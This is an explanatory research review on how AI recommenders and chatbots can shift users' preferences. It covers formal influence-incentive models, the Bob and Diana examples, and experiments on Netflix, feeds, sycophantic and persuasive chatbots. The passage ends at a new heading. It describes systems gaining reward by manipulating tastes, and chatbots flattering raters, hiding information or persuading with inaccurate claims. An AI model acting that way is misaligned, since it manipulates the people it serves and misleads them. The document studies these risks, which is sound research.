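A policy is a complete plan for what the system does in every situation. It is optimal for a given θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ over its horizon, the H steps that the plan covers. Sometimes one policy is optimal for every evaluating state the person could reach, and the system can follow that. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. "Optimal" then has no single meaning until somebody decides which states' scores count, a choice that can't be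 derived mathematically. They prove that any such choice turns the problem back into an ordinary one with a single reward function.

The evaluating state θ is broader than a preference as this report uses the term, because it includes beliefs, moods and hunger. Carroll and colleagues chose this broader state because existing methods of learning rewards cannot distinguish these from preferences. A change in θ may therefore be one of the look-alikes from the first section, such as a corrected belief, rather than a change in preference.

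To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed otherwise. The model assumes that the system has a policy of doing nothing, π₀. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths her evaluating states may take:

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if this holds for every policy that is optimal under it. The definition doesn't require any plan to change her. A reward purely for acting at random would count too, if random actions happened to alter people's tastes. Earlier work treated such changes as accidental side effects and generally assumed they did less harm. Carroll and colleagues include them because this assumption doesn't seem to hold in many real settings.

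### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him one turns him into a believer, and he returns to normal once the system does nothing. Normal Bob scores a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. Bob the believer scores a conspiracy theory at 100 and being left alone at −100. These are the totals over three steps:

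| | By normal Bob's tastes | By the believer's tastes | By his tastes at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Normal Bob would want the system to leave him alone even if he became a believer, but Bob the believer would want more theories even if he returned to normal, so the problem is ambiguous.

A recommender that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen uses the last column. The first theory scores −100, and each later one scores 100 because he is a believer by then. Over two steps, influencing Bob gives a total of 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, it gives 100 compared with 30, so influencing him gives the higher total whenever the horizon exceeds two steps. Over ten steps, the totals are 800 and 100.

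One could object that normal Bob's score of −100 is too mild. If he dreads becoming a believer for ten years, he should score the first theory low enough to outweigh everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believer could then raise his own scores until influence again produced the higher total, and neither would have a reason to stop. The totals also assume that a point for one Bob is worth as much as a point for the other, which nobody can determine from his choices.

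In another of their examples, this assumption leads a system to influence a person who prefers to be left alone both before and after the influence. Before it, she scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Afterward, she scores them at 25 and 20. Adding up her scores as they occur favors influencing her at every step but the last, because she scores both options higher once she has been influenced. Subtracting 20 from both later scores leaves her preferences unchanged but removes the incentive to influence her.

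Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to urge her to exercise. If it does so anyway, she becomes energetic and wants it to keep urging her, even when she is tired. Many people would side with the uninfluenced Bob but the influenced Diana, so a system that always went by people's original tastes would not match their judgments. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only the scores can give both answers. A system would need further information about what makes one change acceptable and the other not, such as whether the theories are false.

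### Why a shorter horizon is not enough

Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons create an influence incentive in a whole class of cases. The person has two possible evaluating states, one particular action moves her from the first to the second, and she can't go back. (Bob can go back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him.) Write r̄ for the average score per step in the very long run, by the tastes she has at each moment. Let π be some policy that the system could follow once she has changed, and let π′ stand for any policy that never changes her. If

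r̄(π, after the change) − max r̄(π′, without the change) > ε

for some positive number ε, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes her.

AI systems gain by changing the preferences they serve because the loss from the change is fixed while the gain keeps growing. In Bob's case, the first theory leaves the system 110 points behind where it would be if it did nothing, and each later theory recovers 90. A long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile, however large the loss and however small the gain per step.

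Short horizons don't remove the problem, as clickbait shows. Suppose an honest article scores 3 with a reader who trusts the site and 1 with a reader who doesn't. A misleading headline scores 4 the first time but destroys the reader's trust. A site that maximizes only its next score will use the misleading headline, because 4 is more than 3. Over two steps, however, a misleading headline followed by an honest article scores 5, whereas two honest articles score 6.

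Looking ahead therefore stops the site from misleading her straight away. If her final visit is known in advance, however, the site does best by saving the misleading headline for last. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon can make new kinds of influence possible, such as building an addictive habit over several weeks. The best horizon depends on which kinds of influence are possible in a given setting, which developers may not know in advance.

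Engineers may not know how long their system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube described a recommender that chose one video at a time by predicting how long the viewer would keep watching afterward. If engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on data from its latest version, each round reflects what the previous version did next. Carroll and colleagues argue that under idealized conditions the system ends up with the same policy as one trained for the long run.

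### Eight rules for whose scores count

Since no choice of horizon solves the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which of the preferences a person holds over time should be used to evaluate each step. Several match standards that philosophers and economists had proposed for people whose preferences change.

The table also shows what each rule recommends in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek has the greatest ambition of becoming a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If his AI assistant encourages him, he will become one and hate it.

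| Rule | What it rewards | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction by the tastes of each moment | Influence him | Leave him alone | Pays for moving people to tastes that score higher |
| Final reward | Approval of everything by the tastes the person ends up with | Influence him | Encourage him | Treats any change as a success if the person approves afterward |
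| Initial reward | What the person wanted at the start | Leave him alone, but keep him a believer if he starts as one | Encourage him | Preference lock-in, and possibly lasting misery |
| Natural shifts reward | What the person would have wanted at each step without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Gives up on helping people develop better tastes, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, if tastes develop as they would have without the system | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often allows little except doing nothing |
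| Myopic reward | Satisfaction at the next step only | Leave him alone, but keep him a believer if he is one | Encourage him | Clickbait, and poor long-term help |
| Privileged reward | Satisfaction by one set of tastes chosen as the right one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Improvements on doing nothing by every set of tastes the person could have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often ends in doing nothing |

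A system that maximizes initial reward can keep a person from changing, even though it gains nothing from a change in the scores it uses. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its client Charlie wants while he still believes in some unhealthy ways of thinking. It then encourages them in every later session, even when he might otherwise have begun to doubt them. Developers could ask Charlie again every month and retrain the chatbot, but he may sincerely repeat his original answer because the chatbot has kept him from changing his mind. An employer who surveys the bus riders every year has the same problem.

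Maximizing initial reward can also change a person's tastes, as Derek's case shows. He wants to be a poet, but living as one would make him lose that ambition. A system that maximizes reward by his original scores turns him into a poet and keeps encouraging him to write, even though he is then unhappy and scores every step at −10. Lock-in is still the more likely result for someone who can get what he now wants without becoming a different person.

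Carroll and colleagues introduce the last rule, which is the most cautious. A policy passes only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every evaluating state the person could reach. The system must then choose a passing policy that no other passing policy can beat under one evaluating state without scoring lower under another. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but would rank staying undecided last in every state, so the system may encourage either career.

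An advantage of this rule is that it doesn't require deciding whether one self's points are worth as much as another's. But a single dissenting self can block everything. Bob's normal self objects to any conspiracy theory, so the system leaves him alone, which seems right. Diana's tired self objects to any encouragement, so her trainer may never speak. If the rule leaves a product with nothing to do, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build that product.

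### Which rules do existing systems follow?

Carroll and colleagues match real-time reward with recommenders that use reinforcement learning, because these systems add up clicks that each reflect the user's preferences at the time. But they say most recommenders then in use chose content for its immediate effect, which is closer to myopic reward.

Which kind of reward describes chatbot training depends on what we count as a step. A rater judges a reply after reading all of it. If each word is a step, this is final reward, because the rater's preferences after the last word determine the score for every word. A chatbot can then gain by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding information, as long as she approves at the end. If each reply is a step and developers reward only the next one, the same training is myopic. A company that collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply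 and trained for the total over a conversation would be using something like real-time reward. If it asked for one rating at the end of the conversation, it would be closer to final reward.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these matches are loose and that treating every word as a possible change of preference is "somewhat stretching the interpretation". The matches also depend on three assumptions: the system can tell from its data what evaluating state a person is in, people in the same state change in the same way, and training covers all the kinds of people the system will later serve. Chatbot ratings fit these assumptions poorly, since they often come from paid raters who never use the product for their own purposes. Training then rewards influence on the raters, and how far that influence carries over to users is a separate question.

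Where the assumptions fail, the learned reward function will be a mixture of many people's judgments in many moods. Carroll and colleagues liken this to privileged reward with a set of tastes that nobody chose and perhaps nobody has. They doubt that such a mixture would happen to strike the right balance. That seems a fair argument against complacency, but it doesn't establish how much any particular system changes its users. (Researchers have measured this in experiments with real people since 2023.)

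### What would have happened without the system?

Three of the eight rules (natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD) need a policy of doing nothing to compare against, and so does the definition of influence. A personal trainer can do nothing by staying silent, but a news feed has to show something, so it is unclear what doing nothing would mean for it.

To study whether social media amplify certain posts, researchers have compared recommenders with chronological feeds, other recommenders, random posts, and no platform at all. Whether a feed counts as having influenced someone can depend on which comparison researchers use. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

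The 2022 simulations used random recommendations as a baseline. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have compared their users with people who could survey everything on offer and choose freely, but random recommendations at least stop the recommender from selecting what users see. A random feed can still shape tastes. If most of a site's videos are about football, a random selection will be mostly football, and the experiments on repeated exposure suggest that some users will come to like it more.

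The baseline can also make a rule too strict or too lenient. A rule that protects the tastes people would develop without the system can be too strict, because advertisers, political parties or a rival company's recommender may have heavily shaped those tastes, and there is little reason to protect them from a good tutor. ParetoUD is too lenient when doing nothing would be very bad for the person. For example, almost any feed is better than a random one by everybody's tastes, so a feed could pass the test and still be much worse than another the company could have offered.

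Carroll and colleagues reply that the idea of doing nothing is still useful for analyzing systems in theory, and that developers should be especially careful where they can't say what doing nothing would mean. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give the developers of a news feed a baseline. They can't get one by switching the feed off for a user who has had it for ten years, because the feed has already helped to form her tastes.

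## 2023 to 2026: experiments with recommenders and chatbots

Researchers can change the feed for some users and leave it alone for others, though nobody can find out what someone who has used a feed for ten years would have liked without it. They have run these experiments with millions of people and have begun similar trials with chatbots.

If the two groups then behave differently, their tastes may still be the same. One group may have seen different options, or learned something about a show or chatbot it hadn't tried before. Recommenders add a complication that the bus and bicycle test didn't have, because they keep an estimate of what each user likes. When that estimate changes, the user gets a different feed and clicks on different things, even if her tastes haven't changed.

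### A million viewers per group

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week experiment on Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For each group, Netflix recommended one category, such as films or unscripted shows, more often and a random selection of other titles less often. The researchers worked out what people watched instead of the demoted titles. If, for example, 100 fewer people watched those titles and 20 more watched a particular drama, 20 percent of the lost viewing went to the drama.

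They used these percentages to check a statistical model of viewing, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results. Apart from chance, the model explains a title's appeal to a viewer like this:

appeal = how well the title fits what she has watched before + a bonus if Netflix recommends it

According to the model, people would watch 16 percent less if Netflix recommended titles at random, 12 percent less if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and 4 percent less if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier. Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that she will watch it. But this effect accounts for only about 7 percent of the difference in viewing between the people who get a recommendation and an average user who doesn't. About half of the difference arises because Netflix recommends titles to people who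 would be more likely to watch them anyway, and the rest because it picks people on whom a recommendation has more effect than usual.

The bonus disappears when the recommendation does, so the model assumes that a recommendation doesn't change tastes by itself and can affect later choices only by getting someone to watch something. If a woman watches a film about sports, the model will predict that she will watch more sports. The film may have made her like sports, or she may have liked them all along, in which case the model's estimate of her tastes has only become more accurate. The experiment is excellent evidence that offers change choices, but it can't show whether they also change tastes, because the researchers compared what people watched while the recommendations were different.

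### The bedtime reminder that kept people up

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest video platforms had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For about a week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each of them had received one. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

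The reminders increased late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.2 percent. Only 18 percent of users in the first group received a reminder, and the typical user gets about 400 videos a day. Eight weeks after the campaign, the first group's late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues think this happened mainly because the reminders gave the recommender new data. It had been showing some users too little celebrity content to estimate whether they liked it. When they watched the reminders, it revised its estimates and gave them feeds that suited them better. In this account, the recommender detected a preference that the user already had, unlike in the sushi example, where the person learned about her own preference.

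The feeds changed in a way that fits this explanation. Recommendations increased most in categories that celebrity fans also tended to watch, such as games and anime, and the increase lasted after the campaign. Users also watched a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the share watched should have risen more in the related categories. Live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, gained no viewers, so people had probably not just become fonder of the app.

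The researchers admit that they can't fully rule out a change in the users. One of their supporting results is also weak. As they expected, celebrity recommendations increased most for people who had previously received a moderate number of them, but none of the differences from the group that had received the most was statistically significant. The effect on total use faded after about six weeks, while the effect on late-night use lasted at least eight. A habit of staying up late would produce this pattern, but a recommender that takes the time of day into account might too. The platform could have separated these explanations by giving both groups the same feed for a few weeks after the campaign. If the first group had still stayed up later, the cause would have been a change in the users.

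### Political feeds

The best-known experiments on political feeds took place during the 2020 American election, when Meta let outside researchers alter what tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw for three months. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) showed some users posts in chronological order. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the posts people saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change measurably affected polarization or the other political attitudes the researchers asked about.

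Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason in an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. For seven weeks in 2023, they randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the site's algorithm or to a chronological feed. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved toward conservative positions, for example on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these accounts after it was switched off. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect years of algorithmic recommendations, so switching off the algorithm is a poor way to find out what people would think if they had never used it.

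Other researchers have tried to make feeds less divisive. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension made the changes on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 election campaign, in some cases for six months. One alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down. Another added news from reliable sources with different political leanings.

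The researchers measured affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one. It fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five alternatives. On a 100-degree scale, the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, which would undo about two and a half years of the average increase in the United States. In an earlier ten-day experiment on X, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down the feed and found a reduction of 2.1 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X.

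It is hard to say whether these people wanted anything different, because someone can feel a little warmer toward the other party's supporters and still want all the same policies. The researchers also took their last measurement while the extension was still running, so they couldn't tell whether the change would last once the old feed returned. They expect the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone, since the extension didn't work on phones and gave writers no reason to change what they posted.

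### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Chatbots offer a more direct test, because researchers can ask people whether they would rather talk to a chatbot or to a human. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of preference, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next. The researchers instructed both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive.

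Afterward, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared both among people who had originally wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human.

These figures are easy to misread as showing that five minutes with an AI made people want AIs. The published group sizes let us work out what the same people had chosen before the conversation:

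| Share choosing an AI | Talked to an AI | Talked to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 67.7% | 62.2% |
| For next time | 70.1% | 45.5% |

At first, most people wanted to talk to an AI. That share hardly changed among those who did, but fell by almost 17 points among those who talked to a stranger. The researchers worded the two questions slightly differently and had no group that talked to nobody, so we can't be sure how much either conversation changed preferences on its own. But most of the change seems to have come from people who found talking to a stranger better than they had feared.

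Their beliefs had changed. After talking to a stranger, people rated human listeners 1.2 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale. After talking to an AI, they rated AIs about 1.1 points more emotionally supportive and half a point less judgmental. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI now expected as much support from AIs as those who had wanted an AI from the start. Someone who wants a kind listener who won't judge her may learn that an AI or a stranger can be one without changing what she wants.

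People who had wanted a human generally didn't rate the AI's company above a stranger's, although they were a little more satisfied with it. They were still more likely to choose an AI next time if they had just talked to one, which also shows that approval and later choice can differ. Only people who had wanted an AI clearly rated its company higher, even though an automated check found the AI equally empathetic toward both groups.

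### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or whatever they liked. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick a chatbot, a human or both, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

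| Topic | Chose an AI, day 1 | Day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

A month of talking to ChatGPT about personal matters made people more willing to do it again and less inclined to choose a human. A month of using it for other things had almost no effect on either. This is better evidence than the five-minute experiments because the question didn't specify that the human was a stranger, and the effect had built up over weeks of ordinary use. Of these studies, it is also the most similar to the bus pass lottery.

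The trial had no group without AI, so we can't estimate the effect of using ChatGPT compared with not using it. We can still estimate the effect of talking about personal matters by comparing with the non-personal group, since any news that made AI more attractive during the month should have affected that group too.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remained in the analysis. Many of the others had dropped out, missed surveys or used the chatbot too little. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave, especially if they had to talk about personal matters every day. The table gives some reason for concern, because on the first day the personal group was already 11 points more likely to choose an AI than the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, a gap that large would be rare between groups formed purely at random. Shi and colleagues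 adjusted their statistical tests for each person's first answer, which corrects for the gap but not for other differences between those who stayed and those who left.

The participants also only said whom they would choose for support, which may not match whom they actually turned to. They answered on the last day, when the habit was at its strongest. A follow-up after a month without the daily task would have shown whether their preference faded like the diner's restaurant habit.

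Participants who shared more problems with ChatGPT and received more empathetic and affectionate replies were more likely to choose an AI at the end. The researchers didn't vary the warmth of the replies, so it may not have caused the change. People who already enjoy confiding in a chatbot also get more sympathetic replies from it.

### What people wanted two years earlier

A much longer study seems to show that people's wishes about AI hardly change. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences describing how they wanted AI systems to behave. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited them back in September 2025, and 530 took part. By then, the share of them who used AI language models every day had risen from 5 to 32 percent. When the researchers showed them what they had written, 92 percent agreed it still reflected their preferences.

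Asking people whether they still agree with their own earlier words is a weak test of whether their preferences have changed. In the Swedish experiment described earlier, people accepted about half of the answers that researchers had secretly reversed. A stricter test would have asked participants to write a new statement before they saw the old one. Kirk and colleagues did let participants edit the old text, and almost half did so, usually with small changes. Only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42 to 50 percent of participants. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI use caused even that change.

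The two results are compatible, because someone can want AI systems to be honest and respectful in both years but confide in a chatbot only in the second. Such broad wishes don't determine most of the choices that daily use might influence, much as Americans with steady political leanings often had no settled view of a particular policy.

What people say they want can also differ from what they reward. Few people would ask for flattery in a written statement, for example. The same researchers had trained some AI models on ratings that participants gave in 2023. These models were more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend than an untrained version, yet participants preferred them.

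### Warm, flattering and personalized chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act anywhere from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

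Their attachment increased, however. People felt sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and the difference grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, although the month of conversations had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something they like less and less.

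If so, it matters which measurement we call the person's preference. She rates the AI as less appealing over time, but she also plans to use it more. A company that counted visits would think it was serving her better every week. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access and may have been reacting to the end of the study.

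In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times over three weeks. People with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) than it was for people with the neutral chatbot.

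This doesn't show that their tastes had changed. The researchers asked people about the chatbot they had been using, and the agreeable one may simply be more pleasant to talk to. In a separate experiment, 55 percent of 500 people who briefly tried all three styles preferred the agreeable one. People who already like agreement will be keener on a chatbot that provides it, even if they rank the two styles as they did before. The gap also appeared early in the trial and persisted, as we would expect if people were responding to the product rather than slowly changing.

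Another result fits a change in standards better. People with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they spent as much time with others as before. Perhaps they found their friends less understanding after weeks with a chatbot that always seemed to understand them. Their conversations with friends may also have actually become worse, since the agreeable chatbot gave more self-centered advice. The difference in satisfaction is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. Because the comparison is with the neutral chatbot, it doesn't show whether people with the agreeable one were less satisfied than people with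 no chatbot.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations, some used one with a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest used one with no information about them. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot over the five days, and personalization had no detectable effect on this increase. After the study, participants overall also found it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI systems and to seek care or friendship from them.

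Personalization also had some effects in the other direction. People with either of the personalized chatbots became less convinced than the others that asking a chatbot for advice was acceptable. Those whose chatbot had access to their questionnaire answers also ended up more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people with the ordinary chatbot did. The researchers suggest that a chatbot using a file of personal data feels more like a machine, and so is less of a substitute for a person. All participants used a chatbot, so it is uncertain how much of the general shift came from the AI and how much from answering questions about AI and relationships for five days in a row.

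### Persuasion and writing assistants

Chatbots can also be used to change people's minds. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with AI models instructed to persuade them. The average model moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive setup moved it by 15.9. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the original shift. Akbulut and colleagues point out that tailoring the arguments to each person added little compared with changing the model's training or its rhetorical strategy. Sandra Matz and colleagues had found in 2024 that messages matched to people's personalities were more persuasive and affected how much they were willing to pay.

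In Hackenburg's study, the most persuasive models were those that made the most factual claims, and they were also less accurate. Much of the effect therefore probably came from changing people's beliefs, sometimes to false ones. People persuaded by false claims are like the voter who supports a war because of an invented attack. Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs, with longer-lasting effects. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and had not begun to recover two months later.

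Support for a candidate is closer to a preference. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that, before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. But a voter can change her mind about which candidate would lower prices while still wanting lower prices.

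Writing assistants can shift people's opinions without arguing with them. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant suggested phrases favoring one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people without an assistant, and their opinions in a survey afterward leaned the same way. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found similar shifts on other social issues. The suggestions had less effect when people read them as ordinary text than when they received them while writing, and warning people about the bias didn't protect them.

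Both groups saw the same suggestions, so information alone can't explain that difference. More likely, people came to believe what they had written, as the Swedish participants did after defending opinions that weren't theirs. If so, a writing assistant may influence its user's preferences more than a chatbot that openly argues with her, because she takes the resulting opinion for her own. But both teams measured opinions just after people finished writing, so we don't know how long the change lasts.

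### Deeper values

In these studies, researchers recorded which shows people watched, whom they said they would confide in, or how strongly they agreed with a policy. We can learn little from these measures about people's values, such as how much they care about independence, loyalty or telling the truth. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose using psychologists' existing questionnaires about basic values to track people who talk to AI systems over long periods. They are particularly concerned about influence spread across many conversations, because most tests check for manipulation within a single one.

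Slow changes in values would be hard to detect. A trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a difference of d standard deviations. For a difference of 0.2, like the one in satisfaction with social life, that is 400 people. If daily use of a chatbot changed how much people valued independence by 0.02 standard deviations a month, a one-month trial would need 40,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting it, far more than any of the month-long chatbot trials had. If the effect kept adding up at the same rate, it would reach 1.2 standard deviations in five years, a very large change. It could equally level off after two months, and a short trial can't distinguish these cases.

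A longer trial would need people willing to go without AI for years, and they are already hard to find. Only 2 percent of those who returned for the *PRISM-X* study had never used a language model, and people who avoid AI probably had different values from the start. Mitchell and colleagues add that volunteers who know researchers will read their conversations may behave differently from people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. Researchers could estimate values from what people write instead of using questionnaires, but Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates weak approximations at present.

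If a trial found that five years with a chatbot had made people value independence less, we would learn little by asking them whether they regretted the change. They would judge it by their changed preferences, as the bus riders would if asked whether they liked the bus.

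## 2024 to 2026: proposals for AI systems that affect what people want

It will take years to find out how far AI systems change people's values, but developers already have to decide what those systems should aim for. Several researchers want to replace fixed preferences with alternatives such as the duties of a role, the reasons behind a choice, or a limit on how much a person may change. The employee who could come to love either commute is a simple test case for these proposals. Suppose she now has an AI travel assistant that could spend a year leading her toward the bus (A) or the bicycle (B). At the start, she rates the bus 6 and the bicycle 5. She would end up rating them 9 and 3 if she became a bus rider, or 4 and 8 if she became a cyclist.

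### The duties of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that developers rely too heavily on preferences, starting with how they infer them from behavior. In a common model, the probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to

exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the value she expects from the option and β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better one. With β at 1, the employee's opening ratings give her a 73 percent chance of choosing the bus, and her ratings after a year of buses give her a 99.8 percent chance. But the opening ratings with β at 6 also give 99.8 percent. A system that assumed fixed tastes could therefore conclude that she had become better at choosing what she always liked, when in fact it had changed what she liked.

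Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role. A narrow system would follow standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think people's preferences can serve as the target for a system with a broad role, because preferences change over time and between settings.

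A role can justify some kinds of influence and rule out others. A fitness coach the employee has hired may push her toward the bicycle, but a neutral travel adviser should only explain both options. An assistant that secretly takes money from the bus company breaches its duties whichever option it steers her toward. Roles also help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which were mathematically identical in the last model of changing preferences. Diana's personal trainer has the job of urging her to exercise, but converting Bob to conspiracy theories is not part of his system's job.

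But an honest adviser could still turn her into a bus rider or a cyclist, depending on which facts it mentioned first, and its duties don't determine which would be better. Checking that it did its duty also wouldn't show how much it had changed her. The norms may also be endogenous. In one of the chatbot experiments, people who had asked for relationship advice for five days came to find it more acceptable to seek care from AI systems. After ten years with such assistants, people negotiating the duties of a good assistant may ask for what they are used to.

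### The reasons behind the ranking

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would record why people care about things and separate lasting values from addictions and fads. A preference ranking leaves out these reasons. An employee who ranks the bus above the bicycle may like to read on the way, be afraid of traffic or be copying her colleagues. The paper proposes thick models for companies, markets and governments as well as for AI systems. At present, a company measures its users' wish for connection by counting daily users, and stock market investors then judge the company by its quarterly revenue.

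Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed a method in which a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as what ChatGPT should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The method records people's values, meaning what they would pay attention to in answering her, rather than their verdict. Some participants who at first wanted to tell her that the Bible forbids it ended up caring whether she could talk to mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combine these judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

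Edelman and colleagues also suggest how to recognize a change for the better. A new value may correct an error or omission in an old one, or it may explain when each of two conflicting values should come first. For example, respect for the listener can help someone decide when to put honesty before tact and when to put tact first. If the employee switches to the bicycle because she realizes she had overlooked how much she likes being outdoors, her ratings alone could not show that reason.

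However, she could probably give an equally good reason for becoming a bus rider, such as discovering how much she values an hour with a book. The Swedish experiment showed that people are good at finding such reasons, even for opinions they never held.

The interviews have a related problem, because the language model may have suggested the concern for mentors instead of uncovering it. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about values that people write down as plain text with an AI system's help, since users may accept whatever the system proposes. They list the difference between real moral help and subtle manipulation as an open question. It remains open despite the 89 percent figure, because people can consider a process fair without noticing that it influenced them. Researchers could learn more by varying the interviewing model's leanings and checking whether participants end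 up with different values.

### A limit on how far a system may move someone

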